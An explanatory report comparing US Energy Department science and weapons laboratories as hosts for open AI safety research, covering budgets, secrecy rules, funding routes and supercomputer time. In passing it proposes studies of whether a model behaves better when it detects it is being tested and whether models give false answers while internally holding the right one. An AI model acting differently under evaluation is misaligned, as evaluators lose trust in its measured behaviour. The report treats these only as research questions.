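# Office of Science and NNSA weapons laboratories as hosts for AI research

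## The two kinds of Energy Department laboratory

The United States Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories. The oldest, Berkeley, dates from 1931, but the system grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The laboratories now design nuclear warheads, run particle accelerators, and study batteries, fusion and the human genome. They also operate some of the world's fastest supercomputers, including Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Aurora at Argonne near Chicago and El Capitan at Livermore in California.

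Those machines, and the people who know how to use them, make the laboratories natural candidates to host research on artificial intelligence (AI). The Genesis Mission, a federal programme begun in November 2025, aims to join the computers, data and AI work of all 17 laboratories. Some of that work could address safety, including whether an AI system behaves as its makers intend and what harm it could do if it did not. A researcher who wanted to study such questions and publish the results, whatever they were, would find very different conditions at different laboratories, depending largely on whether the laboratory works mainly on open science or on the nuclear arsenal.

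### Owners, overseers and operators

The Department of Energy's *Office of Science Laboratories* groups the department's 17 national laboratories by the office that oversees them. The Office of Science oversees ten: Ames, Argonne, Berkeley, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Jefferson, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics and SLAC. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversees three: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. These three are legally designated "national security laboratories" but are more plainly called "weapons laboratories". The other four serve more specialised parts of the department, such as nuclear energy at Idaho and environmental clean-up at Savannah River.

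The Office of Science conducts most of the department's basic research, in fields from nuclear physics to biology, and is the largest federal funder of basic research in the physical sciences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). One of its six main programmes, Advanced Scientific Computing Research, pays for applied mathematics, computer science and computing facilities, and is the closest thing the office has to an AI programme. The office's laboratories also host user facilities, which are publicly funded instruments and supercomputers that outside researchers can apply to use.

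The NNSA, a semi-autonomous agency inside the department, has a narrower job. It is responsible for nuclear warheads, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and naval reactors. Congress created it through the defence act for fiscal year 2000, after an espionage scandal. It has three laboratories. Los Alamos designs weapons, makes parts for them, and has the country's only full-service plutonium fabrication plant. Livermore works on the safety and reliability of the stockpile, partly using the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser that reproduces some of the conditions inside a nuclear explosion. Sandia also works on the stockpile and does much other defence engineering.

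Contractors run all of these laboratories except the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government runs itself. At the others, the government owns the site and equipment, and the contractor (a university, a company or a consortium) employs the staff and manages the work. The Department of Energy's *2024 Corporate Overview* traces this arrangement to the Manhattan Project, when the government wanted to control the production of fissionable material while drawing on the skills of universities and industry. A scientist at Berkeley Lab is therefore an employee of the University of California, and one at Sandia works for a subsidiary of Honeywell. Neither is a civil servant, but the department oversees their work through the contract and regular appraisals of the contractor.

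The two kinds of laboratory have different overseers but share some operators, so a university's role in running a laboratory is a poor guide to how open it is. The University of California runs Berkeley alone and helps run two of the weapons laboratories. At Los Alamos, it is a partner in Triad National Security with the research organisation Battelle and the Texas A&M University System. At Livermore, it is a partner in Lawrence Livermore National Security with the engineering firm Bechtel and others. Battelle also runs Oak Ridge jointly with the University of Tennessee. The connection between Berkeley and Livermore is older than these partnerships. Patricia Falcone, Livermore's deputy director for science and technology, said in IGCC's *How National Labs Drive U.S. Scientific Leadership* (2025) that Livermore began in 1952 as an offshoot of the Berkeley laboratory, after the government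 asked the university's physicists to work on weapons.

### Size, and who pays

Congress gave the Office of Science $8.25 billion and the NNSA $25.4 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). Some accounts put the science figure at $8.4 billion, and Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Congress Cuts Dept of Energy Dollars Shifts IIJA Funding* explains that this total includes money repurposed from the 2021 infrastructure law. The administration's request for 2027 would widen the gap by cutting the Office of Science's budget by 13% and raising the NNSA's by 29%, although the House Appropriations Committee recommended an increase of only 7% for the NNSA. Neither budget goes entirely to laboratories, because the Office of Science also funds university researchers and the NNSA also runs factories.

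The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026) breaks down each laboratory's costs by sponsor. The 17 laboratories spent $23.7 billion in 2025, excluding major construction and the research they choose for themselves. The three weapons laboratories spent half of that, $11.9 billion, and the ten Office of Science laboratories spent $8.3 billion. The six laboratories that matter most for AI compare as follows.

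| Laboratory | Operating contractor | Spending, fiscal 2025 | From the Office of Science | From the NNSA | From the Defense Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | University of California | $1.21 billion | 70% | 2% | 2% |
| Argonne | UChicago Argonne | $1.21 billion | 59% | 9% | 3% |
| Oak Ridge | UT-Battelle | $2.13 billion | 50% | 15% | 4% |
| Livermore | Lawrence Livermore National Security | $2.99 billion | 3% | 78% | 11% |
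| Los Alamos | Triad National Security | $4.10 billion | 3% | 87% | 3% |
| Sandia | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | $4.84 billion | 2% | 63% | 27% |

Sandia National Laboratories' *Facts & Figures* (2026) gives a higher total for Sandia, $5.77 billion, using a wider count of funding that includes construction. The laboratories rank in the same order by staff as by funding. Their own *At a Glance* profiles give full-time-equivalent staff for 2023: about 3,800 at Berkeley, 4,000 at Argonne, 6,500 at Oak Ridge, 9,300 at Livermore and 11,600 at Los Alamos. The order reverses for outside users. Berkeley's facilities served more than 16,000 researchers that year and Argonne's about 7,100, while Los Alamos, with about three times the staff of either, served 1,100.

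The table shows two clusters, but funding varies considerably within each. Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory outside Chicago, drew 98% of its money from the Office of Science and none from the NNSA. Pacific Northwest, in Washington State, is also an Office of Science laboratory but received more from the NNSA (28%) than from the Office of Science (18%). Together, the ten Office of Science laboratories spent about $900 million of NNSA money in 2025, roughly a ninth of their total. Among the NNSA laboratories, Los Alamos gets almost all its money from the NNSA, while Sandia gets more than a quarter of its money from the armed services.

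### How much of the work is secret

A project's funding source is only a rough guide to whether the work is classified. The department's accounts record who paid for a project but not whether it was classified, and the NNSA sponsors plenty of research that is published in ordinary journals. The laboratories' own rules and facilities are a better guide.

Berkeley does no classified work on its site. Under Berkeley Lab's *Controlled and Prohibited Information Categories* (2021), nobody may create, open or store classified information there, even if it has already leaked into the public domain. Two kinds of unclassified nuclear information are also prohibited. Berkeley assumes by default that staff can share what they produce with anyone. According to Berkeley Lab's *Security Clearances* (2025), a limited number of employees hold clearances because their duties include national security projects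 or classified discussions with the department, but they have to read classified material elsewhere. Berkeley Lab notes that even the office handling its national security work stays within an "unclassified fundamental research charter".

Argonne does some classified work. A 2025 job notice, Argonne National Laboratory's *Manager, Security Programs Facility* (2025), sought someone to run classified information security and classified cyber security for the site's "classified user facility". Such work is not new, as the Department of Energy's *Argonne National Laboratory* page lists reviews of the laboratory's classified computer security from 2011 and 2014. During a visit by the NNSA's head, Argonne National Laboratory described its work for the agency as covering nonproliferation, emergency response and some support for the weapons stockpile. The NNSA and the Defense Department together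 fund about 11% of Argonne's spending, so classified research is probably a small part of what the laboratory does.

Oak Ridge does considerably more classified work and is preparing to expand it. Its national security directorate already runs classified supercomputers, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Senior HPC Engineer* (2026), a job notice from August, was for an engineer to design and modernise them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Government Computing Facility* describes a planned classified data centre of about 329,000 square feet, with 70 to 100 megawatts of power and cooling, built to the standard for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. It is labelled a "strategic partnership project", which means that a sponsor outside the Energy Department is paying. An AI team at Oak Ridge could therefore work in the open on one machine while colleagues nearby worked in secret on another,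 an arrangement much closer to conditions at Livermore than at Berkeley.

The three weapons laboratories also do a substantial amount of unclassified science. They spent $298 million of Office of Science money in 2025, slightly more than Pacific Northwest did. About a tenth of spending at each laboratory came from sponsors other than the NNSA and the Defense Department. This totals roughly $1.27 billion, more than Berkeley's entire spending, although it includes homeland security work and money from outside sponsors whose projects may well be secret. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers* shows $56 million from NASA at Los Alamos alone. Los Alamos has a neutron source and a high-magnetic-field laboratory, and it has worked with a biotechnology company to design new proteins using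 AI. Livermore leads open-source software projects such as Spack, a tool for installing programs on supercomputers.

Even unclassified science at a weapons laboratory takes place in an institution organised around secrets, with guards, reviewers and managers whose first duty is to protect those secrets. How much this matters for AI safety depends on the project.

### What open safety research needs from a host

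Open safety research is work on making AI systems safe, with methods and results that can be published and checked by outsiders, whether or not the results are welcome. A laboratory could put every paper it releases on a public website and still fail this standard if it quietly dropped studies that embarrassed a sponsor. Checking matters as much as publishing, and other researchers need enough detail about the method, and access to the same or a similar model, to find a mistake. Three projects show how much the demands on a host can vary.

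The first example is a study of interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A team wants to know whether a language model's internal activity differs when its answer conflicts with information it has evidently learned. The team picks an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It feeds the model thousands of questions, records the activity in each layer, and trains a simple classifier on that activity to tell true answers from false ones. Then it alters the activity along the direction the classifier found, to see whether the answers change. If they do, the pattern helps produce the answers.

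The work has modest costs. It requires a few salaries and enough graphics processors to hold the model and run it many times, which for the largest open models means a sizeable share of a cluster. Many of the best candidates in machine learning are students or foreign citizens, so rules on who may enter the laboratory or log in to its computers could make hiring harder. Nothing in the work is secret or proprietary, and any outsider with similar hardware can repeat it, so publication ought to be routine. Freedom to choose the research question is harder to secure, because a laboratory whose sponsors want AI for physics or weapons may see no reason to pay for a study of why a model gives false answers.

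By contrast, testing whether a model gives dangerous weapons knowledge takes little computing but scarce expertise. Specialists write questions that someone trying to build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon would need answered, put them to the model, and grade the replies for accuracy and usefulness. A good test also has a comparison group of people using an ordinary search engine, since a model that only repeats an encyclopaedia adds little danger. Much of the nuclear expertise is in the weapons laboratories, among people with clearances. A grader may have to know a secret to recognise a right answer, and the answer may itself be classified. Berkeley's rules would bar that part of the test from its site. Chemical and biological tests can draw more on published science, but the specialists who write them also have reasons to withhold the most dangerous questions and answers.

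Such a test therefore cannot be fully open anywhere. But the testers can publish their method and overall result, and a second, independent group of cleared experts can check the rest. The testers' most important freedom is to report the result when it is awkward for the model's maker or the agency that paid for the test.

The last project is a study of a closed model, one whose parameters the company keeps private. Suppose a team wants to know whether the model behaves better when it can tell that it is being tested. With ordinary customer access, the team can send prompts and read replies, at a cost that grows with the number of trials. To examine the model's internal activity or unreleased versions, it needs an agreement with the company that includes confidentiality terms. The host must have lawyers who can negotiate those terms and computers secure enough to satisfy the company. Berkeley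 accepts proprietary information under approved agreements, but only at the lowest of the three federal ratings for confidentiality. A company would be unlikely to give Berkeley the parameters of its best model under that limit, though it might well let staff there query the model remotely. A weapons laboratory could offer far stronger protection.

Stronger protection still leaves open who controls the findings. A company can ask to read the paper in advance, strike out passages or limit which behaviours the team may examine, and it can withdraw access if it dislikes the results. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment unless the company gives them access too. The host may contribute most to this kind of study through its bargaining position, because a public laboratory with expertise or computers that the company wants can insist on choosing its own questions and publishing the answers.

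## How money reaches an AI project at each kind of laboratory

An interpretability study would be a small project at any of these laboratories. Dividing Berkeley's 2025 spending by its 2023 staff gives about $320,000 for each full-time employee, and Livermore's figure is almost the same. At that rate, $2 million would support about two people for three years, with computer time provided separately in kind. The team must still find someone who has both the money and the authority to spend it on such a study. Congress provides most laboratory money for stated purposes, which differ between the two kinds of laboratory.

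### The science account

Congress normally funds both kinds of laboratory through one annual law, the Energy and Water Development appropriations act. The Office of Science has its own account in that law, and the appropriations committees divide the account among the office's programmes. One of these, Advanced Scientific Computing Research, received $1.12 billion for fiscal 2026. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists five parts of that programme, and an interpretability study would fit most easily under applied mathematics or computer science.

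The Office of Science then awards much of the research money by competition. Its programme managers publish a call for proposals, teams from laboratories and universities respond, and outside scientists review the proposals. If the managers choose a team from Berkeley Lab, the department adds the money to its contract with the University of California. The lab deducts its overheads and puts the rest in an account for the lead researcher. A three-year project usually receives its money in yearly instalments, each of which depends on Congress providing enough.

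In return, the office can ask for progress reports, a plan for sharing data, and work that stays within the approved proposal. The subject of the call for proposals is likely to restrict a project more than these conditions do. The Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* for fiscal 2027 lists basic research in mathematics and computer science among the programme's aims, but most of the AI work it describes would use AI for science or build the Genesis Mission's computing platform. An interpretability team could argue that scientists need to know when to trust a model, but the call would have to be broad enough to allow that argument.

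### The weapons account

The NNSA's largest account, Weapons Activities, received $20.4 billion for fiscal 2026. It includes Advanced Simulation and Computing, the programme that builds computer models of nuclear weapons. The programme pays for the simulation software, the research behind it, and machines such as El Capitan. Since the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, the weapons laboratories have relied on simulation, together with non-nuclear experiments and old test data, to judge whether warheads still work.

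NNSA officials agree the programme's goals with the laboratories and divide the money among the laboratories each year. Managers at each laboratory then assign it to teams, usually without an open competition. A Livermore team would have to show that its project helped the stockpile. The project might study whether an AI model that writes simulation code makes errors its users could detect. The NNSA could ask the team to work on its own models and problems, some of them classified. It could also move people to more urgent weapons work, such as the seven warhead modernisation programmes the Department of Energy plans to run at the same time in 2027.

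The NNSA's Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation account would be a more natural sponsor for a test of whether a model gives users dangerous nuclear knowledge. The account received $2.37 billion for 2026 and pays for work on preventing the spread of weapons and responding to nuclear terrorism.

Funding for computing can fall even when funding for weapons rises. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2026) shows that Livermore's funding from Advanced Simulation and Computing fell by a fifth between 2025 and 2026, from $297 million to $238 million, while its total for stockpile research rose by 3%. The 2027 request would raise that total by another 13% but cut computing to $233 million. The administration also wants to cut the Office of Science by 13% but its computing programme by only 1%. For an AI team, the budget of the programme that would pay it is therefore a better guide than the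 size of the whole account.

### Why defence and science money are bargained over separately

The NNSA and the Office of Science both belong to the Energy Department, but only the NNSA's budget counts as defence spending. Laws passed in 2011 and 2023 set separate limits on defence and non-defence spending for several years, so Congress could not use money saved on warheads to pay for physics. Those limits have lapsed, but Congress still negotiates the two totals separately, and the parties often disagree about the balance between them. Within the Energy and Water bill, the Office of Science competes for money with energy research and water projects. The NNSA shares the defence total with the armed forces and the clean-up of old weapons sites.

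The figures below, from the Congressional Research Service, show what this meant for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026.

| Account or programme | Enacted, 2026 | Administration's request, 2027 | House committee's bill, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | $8.25 billion | $7.14 billion | $8.53 billion |
| of which Advanced Scientific Computing Research | $1.12 billion | $1.10 billion | $1.18 billion |
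| NNSA | $25.40 billion | $32.80 billion | $27.07 billion |
| of which Weapons Activities | $20.38 billion | $27.44 billion | $22.07 billion |
| of which Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation | $2.37 billion | $2.39 billion | $2.09 billion |

The House committee would replace the proposed science cut with a 3% rise, but programme managers on the science side still had to prepare for less money than the year before. The NNSA would gain under either plan, so its managers could expect more overall, though perhaps much less than the agency had requested. The Department of Energy plans for NNSA spending to rise from $33.5 billion in 2028 to $35.5 billion in 2031, but those plans do not bind Congress, and the House committee has already offered $5.7 billion less than the request for 2027.

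The threatened science cut may not happen. Congress refused a similar reduction of $1.1 billion that the administration sought for 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of that year's bill. But even the threat of a large cut gives managers good reason to protect existing projects and put off new ones, which is bad for a field as new to the laboratories as AI safety.

Taxpayers for Common Sense calculates that even the House committee's more generous bill would cut the total available to non-defence energy programmes from $16.6 billion to $15.7 billion, including money moved from earlier years. The Office of Science would gain while some other energy programmes lost, so its increase could come under pressure in the final negotiations.

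### What Congress had decided by December 2026

Congress had not settled either budget by early December. The House committee approved its Energy and Water bill 34 to 25 on 20 May, according to APPA, a trade association for public utilities. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own version on 12 November. A stopgap law funded the department until 11 December at roughly the previous year's rate.

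On 8 December the House Appropriations Committee released another stopgap, which according to its *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) would provide full-year money only for Congress itself, military construction and veterans. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), everything else, including both kinds of laboratory, would stay on temporary funding until 19 March 2027, almost halfway through the fiscal year. The amendment also makes a special arrangement for the NNSA by adding a project at Sandia to a list of construction projects with their own spending authority.

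A stopgap funding law generally prevents an agency from starting activities that Congress did not fund the year before. An existing computing programme could still support a new interpretability project, but a new budget line for AI safety would have to wait. A full-year law would not end the uncertainty either. In *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, the Stand Up for Science Foundation warns that the administration could delay or redirect research money unless the bills include stronger protections. The foundation campaigns for science funding, but the risk is a practical one for a small team awaiting its next instalment.

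### Genesis awards and one-off money

Some AI money came from outside the annual spending bills. The July 2025 budget law, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill, provided $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work and $115 million for AI at the NNSA. The NNSA's share is part of a $3.9 billion package that the agency can spend through fiscal 2029, which gives that money some protection from yearly budget disputes.

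The Genesis Mission draws on both this money and older sources. The think tank IFP reported in July 2026 that the department had awarded $320 million to develop the mission's platform of data, models and computers, and had closed applications for another $294 million for teams working on the mission's chosen scientific and engineering problems. Most of the money came from the department's regular appropriations or the laboratories' own research funds, and only some from the 2025 law. The two rounds therefore cannot simply be added to the budgets above, and some of the money might otherwise have gone to other projects.

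Proposals for Genesis money must include some mix of laboratory staff, academics and companies, and the larger awards require partners from all three groups. The Office of Science has used flexible agreements that can tie payment to milestones. None of the 26 challenges that IFP lists is about the safety of AI models, so a safety team would probably have to join a larger project, such as one using AI to speed up reactor licensing. That could be awkward if the team's main finding was that the project's AI was unreliable.

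The administration's biggest proposal is a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, with $1.2 billion to oversee Genesis. The House Science Committee expects the money to support several supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, and partnerships with companies. Including the new office, the request for all the department's science offices rises slightly, from $8.26 billion to $8.38 billion, so the administration can present its plan as a change in priorities rather than a cut. The change would still be large for researchers, because biological and environmental research would lose more than half its budget.

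The proposal had made little progress in the House. The Congressional Research Service found that the $1.2 billion would come from unspent money in the 2021 infrastructure law, and that the House committee's report did not fund or mention the new office. The committee says its bill supports Genesis through the Office of Science, so it may object to the new office or the source of the money rather than to the mission.

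### Research the laboratory chooses for itself

Laboratory-directed research and development (LDRD) gives a laboratory's director some freedom from these programmes. The laboratory adds a small charge to its other work and spends the proceeds on projects it selects. The general ceiling is 6% of a laboratory's Energy Department funding, but defence law requires the weapons laboratories to receive between 5% and 7% of their national security funding for LDRD. On 2025 spending, the minimum at Livermore would be about $117 million, well above the maximum of roughly $70 million at Berkeley.

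Researchers submit ideas, committees of senior staff rank them, and the director or a deputy chooses among them. The department's local office checks that each project is eligible. Projects normally last no more than three years, and a laboratory may not use them to add money to work that Congress or another sponsor already funds. The research must be new and must serve the laboratory's missions. At the weapons laboratories, its legal purpose is to keep the laboratory strong in defence-related sciences, which is broad enough to cover a wide range of AI work.

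The weapons laboratories depend heavily on this money to recruit scientists and keep them publishing. In past years, Los Alamos and Livermore credited it with roughly a quarter of their papers and about half of their postdoctoral researchers, although the charge was only a few per cent. The Office of Science laboratories depend on it less. They tend to charge below the ceiling, and ordinary science grants support many of their postdoctoral researchers.

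LDRD is probably the easiest route for an interpretability team at either kind of laboratory. The team has to persuade only one institution that it needs to understand AI models, and does not have to wait for a suitable call for proposals from Washington. However, the director's independence is limited because the department assesses the contractor that employs the director. The use of laboratory-directed money for Genesis also shows how easily funds meant for local ideas can be redirected to a national priority.

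### Other agencies and companies

Another government agency can hire a laboratory through a strategic partnership project. For example, the Defense Department might pay for a study of whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The laboratory would normally charge the full cost of the work. The Energy Department must first approve the project, checking that it suits the laboratory, will not disrupt the department's own programmes and does not compete unfairly with private firms.

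After that, the sponsoring agency can specify the models, experiments and delivery dates, and it may restrict who sees the results. Sandia has by far the most experience with defence customers of the six laboratories compared earlier, which would help a team win such work but would not make the work more open.

Companies can pay for research in much the same way. They can also sign a cooperative research and development agreement, under which the company and the laboratory each contribute staff, equipment or other resources. The company can also contribute cash, but the laboratory cannot pay the company. A company can negotiate rights to inventions, protection for its secrets and terms for publication.

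For a study of a closed model, access to the model may matter more than funding. At least 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker NVIDIA, have signed memoranda with the department under Genesis. IFP reports that members of the Genesis consortium are expected to contribute "computing power, AI tokens, technical expertise, or in-kind support". Tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure use of their models. Donated tokens could cover thousands of experimental questions, but the team would then depend on a company's donation to test that company's product.

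### NNSA grants to universities

The NNSA also funds unclassified university research through its Academic Programs and through research centres supported by Advanced Simulation and Computing. It wants to train future staff and sustain the sciences the weapons laboratories need. A professor with such a grant can usually publish as other academics do, but the subject has to be useful to the NNSA, and the computing centres are expected to send students to work at its laboratories for a time.

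This route lets defence money support open research without putting the whole project inside a weapons laboratory. For instance, a university could lead the interpretability study while a Livermore scientist advised it. The laboratory's own share is small and shrinking. According to the Department of Energy, Livermore received $4.7 million from Academic Programs in 2025 and $1 million in 2026, and would receive nothing in 2027. Those figures exclude the grants that universities receive directly.

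### The same $2 million from each source

Suppose the team plans to spend its $2 million evenly, at about $667,000 a year. Under the usual arrangements, the following people would have power over the project.

| Source of the $2 million | Who approves it | Who can stop it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Scientific Computing Research | A programme manager, after outside review | The manager, before each yearly instalment; Congress, by cutting the programme |
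| Advanced Simulation and Computing | NNSA and laboratory managers | The same managers, in the yearly allocation or sooner if weapons work needs the staff |
| LDRD | The laboratory's director | The director, at a yearly review |
| Genesis award | The Energy Department | The department, at a milestone or before the next payment |
| Another agency | That agency, with the Energy Department's consent | The agency, at the end of a phase or after giving notice |
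| Company agreement | The company and the laboratory, with the department's approval | Either partner, often at about a month's notice |
| NNSA university grant | The NNSA, after review | The NNSA, before each yearly instalment |

Suppose that after a year, with about $1.33 million unspent, the team finds that a widely used open-weight model often gives false answers even when its internal activity contains the right one. An Office of Science manager could decline to release the next instalment, but would have to set aside a favourable outside review of the original proposal. A laboratory director could end an LDRD project more quietly, because the decision would stay within the institution. A company whose product was built on that model could withdraw its funding within weeks.

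NNSA managers might instead decide that the study deserved more money, because they need to know about unreliable models before weapons designers start using them. Because the study had succeeded, they might then ask the team to repeat it on a classified model, which would end the open project.

The researchers' jobs would probably be safer at Livermore than at Berkeley, because a weapons laboratory with a growing budget can usually find other work for two people who understand AI. However, they might have to drop their original research question. At Berkeley, a postdoctoral researcher could lose their job if the team lost a grant, but the team could take its question to another science funder without changing it much.

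## Who gets time on the supercomputers

The $2 million budget left out computer time, which the laboratories allocate separately. They measure it in node-hours. A node is one of the thousands of linked computers that make up a supercomputer, and a node-hour is one hour's use of one node. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, has 9,856 nodes. A university team with no connection to the Energy Department can apply for free time on Frontier through a public competition. To use a machine at a weapons laboratory, the same team would normally need a partner on the laboratory's staff.

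### Competing for Frontier and Aurora

The largest competition is INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), which the computing centres at Oak Ridge and Argonne run jointly. It distributes up to 60% of the time on Frontier and on Argonne's Aurora. The Oak Ridge centre describes it as open to any researcher or organisation in the world (OLCF, 2026). Citizenship is not a criterion, but each user must pass the host laboratory's access checks. The source of a project's funding is not a criterion either (INCITE, 2024), so a safety team funded by a charity can compete with one funded by the department.

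Months before the application deadline, a team asks one of the centres for a small start-up grant of time, adapts its software to the machine and measures how well the software runs as it adds nodes. It then writes up to 15 pages on the research, with a table showing how many node-hours each milestone needs. Applications for time in 2027 closed on 15 June 2026, and winners could start on 1 February 2027.

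Panels of outside scientists judge the research, with one lead reviewer and two others for each proposal. A separate panel may also assess AI projects. Meanwhile, specialists, mostly from the two centres, check whether the software is ready. A committee of the centres' directors and senior staff then chooses the winners, subject to the department's approval. A losing team can appeal against a procedural mistake but not the judgement of its science.

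INCITE gives the most weight to scientific impact, according to its *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*. Applicants must also show that they need a machine this large, usually because their work would use about a fifth or more of its processors, memory or other resources. For 2026, 142 teams applied and 75 won time, according to *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026). Reviewers considered 88% of the proposals worthy, so about 50 worthy projects got no time. INCITE sets aside a tenth of its time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate, which could help a field as young as AI safety, but only 13 of the 37 who applied that way succeeded.

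The median award on Frontier was 700,000 node-hours, and Berrill and colleagues value an average award at several million dollars, more than the safety team's budget. INCITE may reject a proposal that asks for less than a fifth of the average award, unless it is for computer science that needs much of the machine for a short time or depends on another of its special features.

### Other ways in

The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), run by the Office of Science's Advanced Scientific Computing Research programme, distributes up to 30% of the time on each machine, including Berkeley's Perlmutter. Outside experts and the department's own programme managers review the proposals, and the final choice depends partly on the department's priorities. DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information* lists ALCC's aims as supporting the department's mission, responding to national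 emergencies and widening the group of researchers who can use such machines.

To get time through ALCC, a safety team would have to persuade officials that its work served one of those aims, a requirement INCITE does not have. For the year beginning July 2026, the DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* offered an estimated 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora. The previous round gave more than 38 million node-hours to 56 projects, an average of about 680,000 each, so ALCC is no better suited to small projects than INCITE.

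The directors of the Oak Ridge and Argonne centres control the remaining 10% or so of the time on their machines. They accept requests all year and typically award up to a few thousand node-hours, often to teams preparing for one of the competitions. They can also support work that is useful to the centre. Applying to a director is the quickest route for a small study, and very few people make the decision.

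The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) at Berkeley holds its own annual competition for time on Perlmutter. It accepted applications for 2026 from August to October 2025 and required every proposal to support the mission of the Office of Science. The office's programme managers distribute most of the time among projects in their fields. NERSC supports many more projects than INCITE does, and much smaller ones, so an interpretability team with an Office of Science grant would probably find Perlmutter the easiest of the three machines to get time on. A team without such a grant would first have to persuade a programme manager that its work belonged on Perlmutter.

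| Route | Machines | Who decides | What counts most |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Frontier, Aurora | Centre directors and senior staff, after outside review | Scientific impact and need for a very large machine |
| ALCC | Frontier, Aurora, Perlmutter | Office of Science, after internal and outside review | Merit and the department's priorities |
| Directors' time | Frontier, Aurora | The centre's director | Preparation for larger awards, or value to the centre |
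| NERSC's annual call | Perlmutter | Mostly Office of Science programme managers | Fit with the office's mission |

### What users owe in return

Time is free for users who mean to publish. INCITE's 2008 guidance required leaders of such projects to intend to publish their results in open, peer-reviewed literature. Under the current rules, anyone who wants to keep results proprietary must still pay the full cost. A team that uses proprietary software or data pays nothing for computing time if it does not claim the results as proprietary. In principle, then, a team could study a company's closed model on Frontier for free and publish its findings, if the company allowed both.

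Under the rule, a team can still leave out a result that would embarrass its sponsor. The computing centres ask for quarterly reports on progress and publications and can take back unused time, but they do not check whether a paper includes every finding.

The centres also bar users from bringing classified information, personal data and information about developing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A test of whether a model provides dangerous weapons knowledge would be hard to run on Frontier or Aurora even if nothing in it were classified, because the rules could prohibit the questions and the correct answers.

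### How much computing a safety project needs

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token of training text. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens therefore needs:

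6 × (7 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 4.2 × 10^22 operations

A Frontier node can in theory perform about 1.53 × 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision commonly used for training. Real programs run more slowly because processors wait for data and for one another. At 30% efficiency, a node performs about 1.65 × 10^18 operations in an hour, and the training run takes about 25,000 node-hours. With the whole machine, the team could finish it in under three hours.

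Training runs can reach 30% of the theoretical maximum speed, but not all do. A project summary in INCITE (2026) describes an Oak Ridge team that reached 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second while training a turbulence model on 32,768 of Frontier's processors, with eight to a node. That is about 18% of the theoretical maximum. At that rate, the 7-billion-parameter model would take about 43,000 node-hours, which is still only 6% of a median INCITE award.

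One trillion tokens is a small amount by current standards. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on that much text would take about 380,000 node-hours at 30% efficiency, more than half a median award. A safety team might instead train 20 models of that size, each on a different set of 1 trillion tokens, to see which data made a model more likely to give false answers. That would take about 510,000 node-hours and fit INCITE well.

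The interpretability study described earlier needs far less computing time, because it examines a model that someone else has trained. Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters, few enough to fit in the memory of one Frontier node, and the team gives it 100,000 questions of 500 tokens each. This would take about 25 node-hours at two operations per parameter per token and a poor efficiency of 5%. Repeating the experiment with 100 different alterations to the model's internal activity would take about 2,500 node-hours. A director could grant that much time, whereas INCITE would probably consider the request too small.

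AI companies have far more computing power than the laboratories. In October 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. If each matched the newest Google chip of the time, a million would have about 150 times Frontier's theoretical speed at 16-bit precision and could train the 7-billion-parameter model in about a minute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that gives an assumed 5% of its computing to safety research. For a company with a million such chips, that share would equal seven or eight Frontiers.

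A public supercomputer can support most studies of existing open-weight models and the training of small models for research, but outsiders can't use it to reproduce a leading company's largest experiments. No AI company controls these machines.

### Whether safety projects have won time

None of the 2026 projects that INCITE describes is mainly about the safety or interpretability of AI models. Only two come under computer science, and one, led by JPMorgan Chase, is about quantum algorithms. The other is AuroraGPT, an Argonne project to build language models for science. It is the closest of these projects to research on general-purpose AI, and it received 3 million node-hours on Aurora, up from 770,000 in 2025. Its plans include training models to follow instructions and using reinforcement learning to produce "aligned chat-based interfaces", but the purpose is to make a useful scientific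 assistant.

Several other projects include work that overlaps with safety. A team led from Berkeley Lab is building a model of veterans' medical histories to identify patients at risk of suicide, and plans to develop ways of explaining the model's behaviour to doctors. The turbulence team calls its model "trustworthy". These researchers want accurate predictions in one field. They did not apply to study whether a chatbot deceives its users, though their methods might help someone who does.

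The absence of safety projects is weak evidence of bias against the subject, since a list of winners does not show who applied. Many safety researchers may not have applied, because their studies are too small or they can rent processors commercially. Some may have used ALCC or a director's grant instead. But INCITE's preference for huge calculations does favour people who build models over people who examine them.

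### Machines at the weapons laboratories

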